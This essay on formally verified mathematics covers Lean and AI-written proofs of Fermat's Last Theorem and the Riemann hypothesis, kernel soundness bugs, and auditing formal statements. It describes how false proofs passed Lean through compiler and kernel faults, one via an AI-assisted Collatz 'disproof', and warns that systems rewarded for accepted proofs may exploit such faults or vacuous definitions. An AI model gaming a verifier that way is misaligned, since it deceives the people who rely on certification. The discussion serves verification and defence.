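Nobody knows what share of published theorems are false. People find errors only when they look closely, and they usually choose to formalise theorems they expect to be true. The evidence suggests that experts are good at judging whether an approach works and much worse at making sure every step is right.

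A proof assistant is far better than peer reviewers at checking the steps. Hales and colleagues consider a HOL Light proof more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than one that has only passed peer review. They didn't measure this, but they had good reasons to believe it. Experts have closely studied HOL Light's kernel, which has only a few hundred lines, and a separate program, HOL Zero, confirmed the main part of the proof. Proof assistants can still fail, as Lean's bugs show. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that a sign error led OpenAI to retract three of the papers it had released in October 2026, and that none of the three came with Lean code.

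Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes* says that formalising a proof used to take specialists months or years. Flyspeck took many people about 20 years of work in total. An AI system has since formalised Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proofs about packing balls in higher dimensions.

Even when formalizing a proof takes less work, people still need to check the definitions. In a 2022 talk described in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), Commelin warned that a wrong definition, whether accidental or malicious, could make a theorem trivial. If the liquid team had defined their spaces of measures so that each contained only zero, the main theorem would have been easy to prove and useless. The formal statement would have looked the same to anyone who didn't check the definition.

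Both teams therefore published tests of their definitions. Flyspeck's tests include proofs that the square root of *x*, multiplied by itself, gives *x*, and that a set with one member has size 1. The liquid team wrote examples that let readers check whether the new objects behave as they should. Such tests can't prove that a definition is right, but they let people who never read the proof look for mistakes in the statement being proved.

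## Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's ten results: what people must still read

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

The equation *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has many solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 2, such as 3, 4 and 5, but Fermat's Last Theorem is that it has none when *n* is 3 or more. Number theorists have understood Wiles's proof for about thirty years, so in this case understanding came long before machine certification.

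Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 129 pages. The formal proof has 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as Mathlib. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reported that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, with only occasional guidance from people. Claude proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them.

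Hardly anyone will read 13 million lines, so it matters what people can conclude from the sentence "it is checked in Lean".

### Buzzard's four questions

Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the Fermat code. In November 2026 he published, on his blog Xena, four questions that people should answer before they rely on such a proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
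2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean gets through all of it without an error?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Could the proof have passed by exploiting a fault in Lean?

Nine days later the Lean and Mathlib communities used the same questions to judge the Riemann proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line of Lean, but the line is easy to get wrong. Buzzard gave this example:

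```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. A correct version excludes zero:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any proof of the false version. But many statements are far longer than Fermat's. Buzzard described a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

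The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

That evidence is good, but as with the four-colour theorem, it rules out only mistakes that make the statement false. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so the statement would be false if the definition of the list left out one of these groups. The evidence doesn't rule out a definition that let in extra groups, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

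Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code among the papers OpenAI released in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

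Buzzard could not answer the second question on his own computer, which ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

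Compiling isn't enough either. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk had an AI system formalise a proof, which took about 30 hours. He asked other Lean users (Grechuk 2025, *Zulip Chat Archive*) whether it would be enough to also check that the statement was right and that the code contained neither `sorry` nor `admit`, which does the same job. It would not, because of the third and fourth questions.

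The third question arises because a statement can look right and mean something else. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a file can replace Lean's usual natural numbers or arithmetic with its own versions, then display what looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. To rule this out, someone writes the statement in a separate short file that relies only on trusted definitions, and a program called comparator checks that the long proof ends in exactly that statement. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, this guarantee assumes, among other things, that the sandbox works and that at least one of the kernels that check the proof is correct.

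### A few lines that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits soon found a much shorter "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how the "proof" relied on two ways of evaluating the same expression that gave different results.

Lean can evaluate an expression by working through its definition, with the kernel checking the steps. It can also translate the expression into machine code, run that code and accept the answer, which is faster. Trail of Bits used an operation that extracts a piece of a text, and asked for one byte at a position an enormous distance past the end. By definition the result is empty, but the machine code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it was not, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

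The kernel had applied its rules correctly, but one of its assumptions was false. Proofs that use Mathlib normally need at most three standard axioms. Lean's list of axioms for this proof included a fourth, which amounted to assuming that the machine code had given the right answer. Anyone who looked at the list would have seen it. The Lean team merged a first repair about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining disagreement within five days.

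A similar fault had appeared a year earlier. UInt64 numbers run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again at 0, so 2⁶⁴ becomes 0, and subtracting 1 gives 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) showed that the kernel got this answer but the machine code got 1, which again allowed a proof of a contradiction. Nicely had used such disagreements to find errors, but in these cases Lean accepted both answers as facts, so the disagreement allowed false proofs instead of revealing the error.

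### Faults in the kernel

Other faults were in the kernel itself, and checking the list of axioms does not reveal them. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it.

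Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it dropped some unused parts without checking them. A meaningless expression in one of those parts could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long disproof to a short example on July 28, and the developers posted a fix an hour later. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because an earlier stage of Lean catches such expressions, so triggering it required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

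More worryingly, a second checker had also accepted the disproof: nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another language. It checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated fault that let an expression in the disproof pass. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda fault.

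Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) used this to question the value of second checkers, arguing that they can fail too. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. De Moura replied that the false proof had relied on two distinct faults, and that an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

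De Moura is right about accidental mistakes, because two kernels with unrelated faults would rarely both accept the same mistake. But that reasoning assumes mistakes are accidental, as those of Hume's clerks were, and doesn't cover a system that searches for a file both kernels will accept.

Programmers have found more kernel faults with AI. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which Lean (2026) fixed on July 22. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported another that the company's internal models had found. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it may miss some that are, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but not confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored its earlier answers in groups, and once A, B and C were in one group it accepted that A equals C. According to the Lean release notes, its answer therefore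 depended on the order of the checks. A specially written file used this to make two parts of one definition disagree, and derived a contradiction.

This may be a sign of progress as much as of danger. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports that people had found very few such faults before 2026 and that discoveries spiked briefly once AI models became good at looking for them (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Still, Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious code. This precaution is sensible because a system rewarded only for getting proofs accepted is rewarded as much for exploiting a fault as for writing a valid proof.

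Breitner responded by having Claude write, under his close supervision, a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that set theory is free of contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

The reasoning is also circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a fault in the official kernel would matter only if that proof happened to rely on it, and people can run the proof through other kernels as well. The compiler might also change a sound program into an unsound one, which is the risk Thompson described in his lecture. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified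 Kernels*, thinks it very unlikely that the compilers for both languages share the same fault. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so these extra checks take little time.

Some specialists still expect a flawed proof to pass machine checks. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a bet that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result will pass comparator despite a flaw that at least two experienced Lean programmers miss for 48 hours or more. The bet covers proofs that exploit faults in Lean and proofs whose statements are subtly wrong. Better kernels reduce only the first risk.

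### A theorem about perfect numbers that says nothing

A number is *perfect* if it equals the sum of its divisors, leaving out the number itself. The first two are 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 and 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether an odd perfect number exists. Suppose an AI system announces a proof that none does, and its file contains this statement:

```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

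def NoOddPerfect : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n > 1 → Odd n → ¬ IsPerfect n
```

The first line defines a number as perfect if its divisors add up to it. The second definition states that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect. Both look reasonable, but in Lean `n.divisors` includes *n* itself. Any number greater than 1 has at least the divisors 1 and *n*, so the sum is at least *n* + 1 and can't equal *n*. The statement has a correct proof, but the proof is far too easy because no number greater than 1, odd or even, is perfect by this definition.

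Every kernel would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would look normal. Comparator would not help if the separate file had the same definition. One could also prove that every perfect number greater than 1 is even, that every one is odd, and that every one is divisible by 17, because no number greater than 1 would fit the definition.

Someone who tried to prove that 6 is perfect would find the mistake immediately, because the definition includes 6 itself in the sum, and 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is 12. The Flyspeck and liquid tensor teams published tests of their definitions to catch such mistakes. The system could also have used Mathlib's existing definition, which has `properDivisors` where this one has `divisors`. Hales says Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Other theorems depend on these definitions, so people have had many chances to notice a wrong one.

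### OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten results that an internal model had found, each with a formal proof in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of the release people needed to read. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, 379 times the size of the files with the formal statements, which came to 55.6 kilobytes. People could therefore skip nearly all of the release if they trusted Lean's kernel to check the proofs.

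But those short files contained 218 new definitions for 38 theorem statements. One result concerns the difficulty of finding the closest point in a lattice, a problem important in cryptography. Its file had 40 definitions, including the system's own definition of a computing machine. Kallel and El Louadi pointed out that someone has to compare each such definition with its standard meaning, as with `IsPerfect`. The files would have been easier to audit if they had used Mathlib's definitions wherever those existed. OpenAI described the development in its records as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI had reviewed it.

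The fourth result caused a dispute. Alain Connes had conjectured that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built from them, and OpenAI's model found different groups with the same algebra. Within a day a critic objected that these groups did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Others found an apparent mistake in the objection, which seemed to be machine-generated. Some people asked language models to decide who was right. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved, and Kallel and El Louadi had found no public sign that a specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

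They used the dispute to argue that reading the statement may not be enough, because an auditor might also have to check that the lemmas in the proof apply to the groups in question. This seems wrong, because they also found that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the groups satisfy the condition, since the kernel would have rejected a lemma that did not apply. Reading the definitions could have settled the objection without reading the proof.

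For contrast, Kallel and El Louadi described an OpenAI result from May 2026 that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day it was announced, five mathematicians published a shorter proof that they had checked themselves, with an account of where its main ideas came from. Other mathematicians absorbed the result within weeks. Two cases can't show that the shorter proof made the difference, since Erdős's problem is also much easier to state than Connes's. But the shorter proof gave readers an idea of why the conjecture was false, which no audit of definitions could have done.

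A later audit of the August results was more reassuring. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports on the ten chapters of OpenAI's manuscript and found no confirmed mathematical error in a main result. But the reports came from the authors' own project and varied in depth, and some chapters, including the one on Connes's conjecture, had only one report. Since then Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, has found another pair of groups that refutes the conjecture, though OpenAI proved the stronger result that infinitely many such groups have the same algebra.

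One apparent error came from the auditing itself. An early report on the sixth chapter objected that a formula contained the probability of success where the argument needed the probability of failure. The printed formula had a bar over one symbol, which turns success into failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was therefore valid only for the extracted text. A Lean file avoids this risk because people and the kernel read the same characters.

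The most serious reservation was about the eighth chapter, on the volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer found the written argument too compressed to check in full and asked for major revisions. The theorem also has a formal proof, so it is true if its formal statement is right, whatever the written version leaves out. But people who want to know why it is true need the written version, so the reviewer's complaint still matters.

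### When the remaining reading is hard

To judge whether a theorem is true, people need to read only the statement, the definitions and the list of assumptions, provided they have good reason to believe that the proof compiles and that no fault in Lean has let an error through. This is far less than reading the whole proof, but what remains can be difficult even when it is short.

The order of two phrases can change what a statement means. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a number larger than every number" is false. Kallel and El Louadi give the formal Kepler conjecture as an example of this kind of mismatch. Its error term has a constant *c* that may be different for each arrangement of balls, but they think the intended theorem needs a single constant for all of them. The difference is harmless here because the conjecture is about the density of each arrangement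 separately, though it takes some mathematics to see that and the kernel can't help.

The formal statement of the Connes result raises a harder question of this kind. It defines one property of a group by testing the group against a collection of mathematical objects, and Lean's rules limit how large those objects can be. Kallel and El Louadi left it to specialists to decide whether the limit matters. Deciding requires knowledge of both Lean and the theory of the algebras involved, and few people have both.

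It can also be unclear which statement people wanted proved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, and described this as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The theory is a simplified version of the physics that holds atomic nuclei together. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post that is very hostile to OpenAI, objects that the Lean code proves existence only in a weak sense. Roughly, the code shows that a series of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties a physicist would want. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem specifically excludes such a solution to the existence part unless it also establishes properties of the limit. In a case like this, someone has to read the Lean statement and also compare it with the prize problem and with OpenAI's announcement.

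Most people will rely on somebody else to do this reading. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, calls this an appeal to authority in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but would not claim to know that OpenAI's theorems are true without studying them. That standard is stricter than the one in the trust argument, and it would rule out most of what mathematicians know about fields other than their own. Still, Friedman's worry is stronger for definitions than for proofs. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the kernel, but someone who can't judge a definition has to take an expert's word for it, and as of August OpenAI had not named an expert who had checked the definitions.

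### Whether another AI can do the reading

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this task, even in principle. Like De Millo and colleagues, they hold that the step from an informal question to a formal statement can't itself be formal. A formal check would need a formal version of the question, which would itself need checking, so they conclude that only a human judgement can end the process.

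The argument shows that comparing a paper with its Lean file can't end in a formal proof, but not that the judge must be human. An AI model that reads both and reports that they disagree is making an informal judgement, as a mathematician would. People can measure how often such judgements are right, for example by planting mistakes in correct statements and counting how many the model finds. If it found more than experts do, it would be strange to rely only on experts.

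A better reason for caution is that the reviewer may share the author's mistakes. If a model gets a definition wrong when writing a statement, a copy of that model may make the same mistake when reviewing it. The August release had this weakness if the reviewing agents ran on the same model that wrote the statements, or a closely related one. A good record on planted mistakes would also be weaker evidence of reliability on concepts so new that no expert had yet settled the right definition.

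AI can reduce how much people have to read while leaving the final decision to them. One system could write the formal statement, and another could write its own version from the original paper without seeing the first. They could then try to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent. If they succeed, a mistake in one must have a counterpart in the other. If they fail, a person can look at the point where the proof failed. For example, an attempt to prove that the faulty definition of a perfect number is equivalent to Mathlib's would fail at 6, and the person would only have to decide whether 6 is perfect.

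## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof certified before it was understood

Machines checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but people are still working out why the theorem holds. By contrast, number theorists had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years before Claude formalised it.

### What the hypothesis states

The *Riemann zeta function* starts as an infinite sum:

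ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For example, ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.645. The sum settles on a value only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of these have real part 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) reports that an online database lists more than 103 billion of them, all with real part 1/2.

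The zeros determine how far the primes stray from a smooth pattern. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, notes that there are 78,498 primes below a million and that a formula by Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627. The formula is off by 129. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) for every *x* ≥ 2,657. This limit is about 550 for a million and about 10⁵¹ for 10¹⁰⁰, whereas a single zero with real part 0.6 would produce errors of around 10⁶⁰ for numbers near 10¹⁰⁰.

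Billions of examples are weak evidence here. Gauss's formula for the number of primes up to x overestimates the count in every case anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it underestimates the count infinitely often.

### What Alpöge released

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website with 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files (HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, 2026). He published no version for people to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. Three days later he said the number was a joke, according to a Japanese summary of a WIRED report (HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*), so it is not evidence of how long a written proof has to be.

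The work took about six weeks. It began on October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, and the main breakthrough came on November 15. By the next day the method also covered the *generalized Riemann hypothesis* for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the zeta function but with weights, such as those in 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, that follow a repeating pattern. They describe how primes are distributed among groups, such as those that leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4.

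Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length Alpöge's note on who did what. Alpöge had seen how to combine two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where the same combination might prove the real theorem. Claude then supplied steps that Alpöge had not foreseen, tens of them by his account. The one he described was the length of a chain of transformations on which the proof depends.

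He was frank about what he did not understand. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he had limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. He had based his description of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense". He wrote that he was releasing a complete argument before he had mastered the large area of mathematics around it (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). He therefore had good reason to believe the theorem and some grasp of the plan, but he could not yet have explained the proof to a colleague.

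### How people checked the proof

The checks followed Buzzard's four questions, which were about the statement, the compiling, the match between the two, and possible faults in Lean. The fullest record is by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists each check with its result and, for most, the time it finished.

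The formal statement was the easiest part, because it was already in Mathlib. More than a year before anybody had a proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that added it.

Mathlib's statement applies to any complex number *s* where the zeta function is zero. If *s* is neither 1 nor a trivial zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then its real part must be 1/2. The trivial zeros are written as −2(*n* + 1) because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the trivial zeros start at −2.

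A reader still has to know that Mathlib's zeta function is the right one, but can check this without reading its technical definition. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. Together, these properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, which the statement excludes. The Flyspeck and liquid tensor teams' tests could catch mistakes in a definition but couldn't rule them out, as these two theorems do.

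Someone who distrusts complex numbers altogether could ask for a different statement. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about ordinary divisors. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of all the divisors of *n*, and let *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Then the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every *n*,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + e^*H*ₙ × ln *H*ₙ

For 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A formal version of this needs far fewer definitions, so there are fewer places where a mistake could go unnoticed. Sutherland also tested whether the new proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics.

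Sutherland then compiled all 175,187 files without an error, finishing by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Without this check, somebody could have changed the meaning of the statement by altering the library it relies on.

Lean listed only its three standard axioms as used in the proofs of the five main theorems. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a member to be chosen from any non-empty collection. The third makes related things equal once they have been put in the same group. None is about prime numbers, so the proof did not assume its own conclusion.

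Members of the community then put the five statements in a separate file, and both comparator and a similar tool in con-leche confirmed that they matched Alpöge's theorems.

The last task was to check the proof itself. A tool called lean4export wrote every definition and step to a plain 61.6-gigabyte file. The file contained no instructions for the computer to run, so nothing malicious in the original code could interfere. Two programs checked this file on the first day, and two others checked the compiled Lean files directly.

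| Checker | What it read | Result on November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 by about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Exported proof | Accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Exported proof | Accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 by about 21:55 UTC |

A thread is one of the tasks that a computer runs in parallel, so nanoda's half-hour of work would take a single thread up to 37 hours. Lean's own kernel can use only one thread, which is why Sutherland's run of it on the exported file was still running on November 22, as *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports.

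Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but passed once Sutherland raised it. Slightly older copies of con-leche and its Rust counterpart con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they could not handle one kind of definition in it. Neither event counts against the proof, since the checkers stopped without finding an error.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which might trouble a sceptic because the result being tested was also Anthropic's. But he published the files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, so anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the work. Dozens of people compiled the code and got exactly the same exported file.

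On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that all four of Buzzard's conditions were met and that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to the Hindustan Times, James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof took years to become that sure.

### What several checkers can and cannot rule out

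Running one checker many times is much less useful than running several that different people have written. The table shows why.

| Possible fault | Would rerunning the same checker expose it? | Would a separately written checker? |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error in one computer | Yes | Yes |
| A mistake in one checker's code | No | Yes, unless the other has a matching mistake |
| A contradiction in Lean's logic | No | No |
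| A wrong formal statement | No | No |

A program with a bug makes the same mistake every time, just as Nicely's Pentium kept giving the same wrong answer. Nanoda is written in Rust and Lean's kernel in C++, so there is no particular reason for a bug in one to appear in the other.

The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but the last two risks in the table also remain. Con-leche's soundness proof largely addresses the first, since it assumes only that set theory is free of contradictions. If set theory did contain one, most of modern mathematics would be in doubt along with the Riemann hypothesis. The risk that the wrong statement was proved is very small here, for the reasons already given.

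The checkers could share other faults. Nanoda and con-leche both read the file that lean4export wrote, so a mistake in that tool could affect both, though not lean4lean, which did not use the file. People who write checkers also read the same descriptions of Lean's rules and may misread the same passage. In July, two checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, through two unrelated faults. Still, an AI system that had searched for a way to get a false proof past Lean's kernel would also have had to get it past three other programs, one of which has a proof of its own soundness. Nobody can calculate the exact chance of that, but it seems far lower than the 1 or 2% that Maynard left open.

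### Using the theorem before anyone could explain it

Mathematicians began to rely on the result almost at once. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites Alpöge's announcement, the names of three theorems in his main file, the exact version of the code and Sutherland's checks, where a bibliography would ordinarily list a paper.

Another early application is Neroli's *On the Fujii conjectures* (2026), which uses the hypothesis for a single L-function to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another. Both concern an observation that Pafnuty Chebyshev made in 1853. Every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and those that leave 3 seem to be ahead. Up to 20, the primes that leave 3 are 3, 7, 11 and 19, while those that leave 1 are 5, 13 and 17. Chebyshev claimed that the primes that leave 3 always have the larger total if each prime *p* counts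 for e^(−*xp*) and *x* shrinks towards zero. Hardy, Littlewood and Landau later proved that this claim is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for the L-function with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The certified proof covers that function, so Chebyshev's claim is now a theorem.

Mathematicians could use the result without understanding Alpöge's proof. Hundreds or thousands of papers had already assumed the hypothesis, so its consequences were known, and certification made many of those conditional results unconditional. In software terms, the hypothesis was an interface that mathematicians had built on for decades before it had an implementation. The proof covers only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, however, and many papers assume the hypothesis for wider families, so those results remain conditional.

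### The idea behind the proof

The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns equations in clock arithmetic, where the numbers start again at 0 after reaching some prime *p*. For example, the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 with *p* = 7 has four solutions: *x* = 0 with *y* = 1 or 6, and *x* = 2 with *y* = 2 or 5. One would expect about 7, and the theorem is that for equations of this type the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*, which here is about 5.3. The Riemann hypothesis gives a similar square-root bound on the error in counting primes.

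Stepanov's method counts zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial can be zero several times over at the same point, as (*x* − 2)³ is at 2, and mathematicians call the number of times its *multiplicity*. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. So if we can build one that is zero *m* times over at each of *N* solutions, then

*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, and therefore *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

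The hard part is making *m* large while keeping *D* small. Stepanov used derivatives, as in calculus, to confirm that a zero is repeated. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody had managed to carry the method over to the original hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta function is a series whose exponents follow a pattern such as the squares:

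1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …

Squaring this series gives a *q*⁵ term of 8*q*⁵, because there are eight ways to write 5 as a sum of two squares if order and signs count. Theta functions therefore carry information about whole numbers, and they are also very symmetric. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one automorphic form into another. In Alpöge's account, each lift in the chain imitates one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*, so studying the primes up to a million would take 1,000 lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

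Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, his account connects the primes with theta functions and with elliptic curves, the kind of curve in the clock-arithmetic example. One of the central ideas is to build objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. This resembles Stepanov's argument, with divisibility apparently playing the role for whole numbers that multiplicity plays for polynomials. A polynomial with a tenfold zero must have degree at least 10, unless it is zero everywhere. Likewise, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024, unless it is 0.

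The latest exposition, a note by the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz called "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", is much shorter. Holtz posted the six-page note on December 2, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes it. It proves that the hypothesis follows from a single inequality. Holtz takes a weighted sum over certain primes, samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and gives the sample at *j*⁴ a weight of 4*j*³. That weight is close to the gap between one fourth power and the next (from 100⁴ to 101⁴ the gap is 4,060,401 and the weight is 4,000,000), so the samples can stand in for an average over all numbers. If the total always stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a zero away from the line would make the sum swing past that limit.

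Holtz's note uses only mathematics known before November 20 to show a trained reader why it would be enough to prove one inequality, that the total stays below the limit. The note does not prove the inequality, which is the hard part and requires the theta lifts. To learn why the inequality holds, the reader still has to go to Rubinstein's outline or the Lean code.

These accounts also strengthen the case that the proof is correct. If the original file had passed by exploiting a fault in Lean, nobody would have found a recognisable mathematical argument inside it. Avigad thought mathematicians had always gained confidence in proofs by understanding them. In this case, some of that confidence came after the proof was certified.

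### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge admitted on November 24 that his code "is full of garbage". The next day Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted the version of about 76,000 lines. It keeps the five main theorems, and independent checkers accepted it. The ratio is

17,374,215 / 76,000 ≈ 229

so more than 99.5% of the lines have gone. That may flatter the result a little. With comments and blank lines the short version has about 113,000 lines, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis: Claude cuts AI proof by more than 99%*, which summarises a report by heise online. If the original count also includes them, the fairer ratio is about 154.

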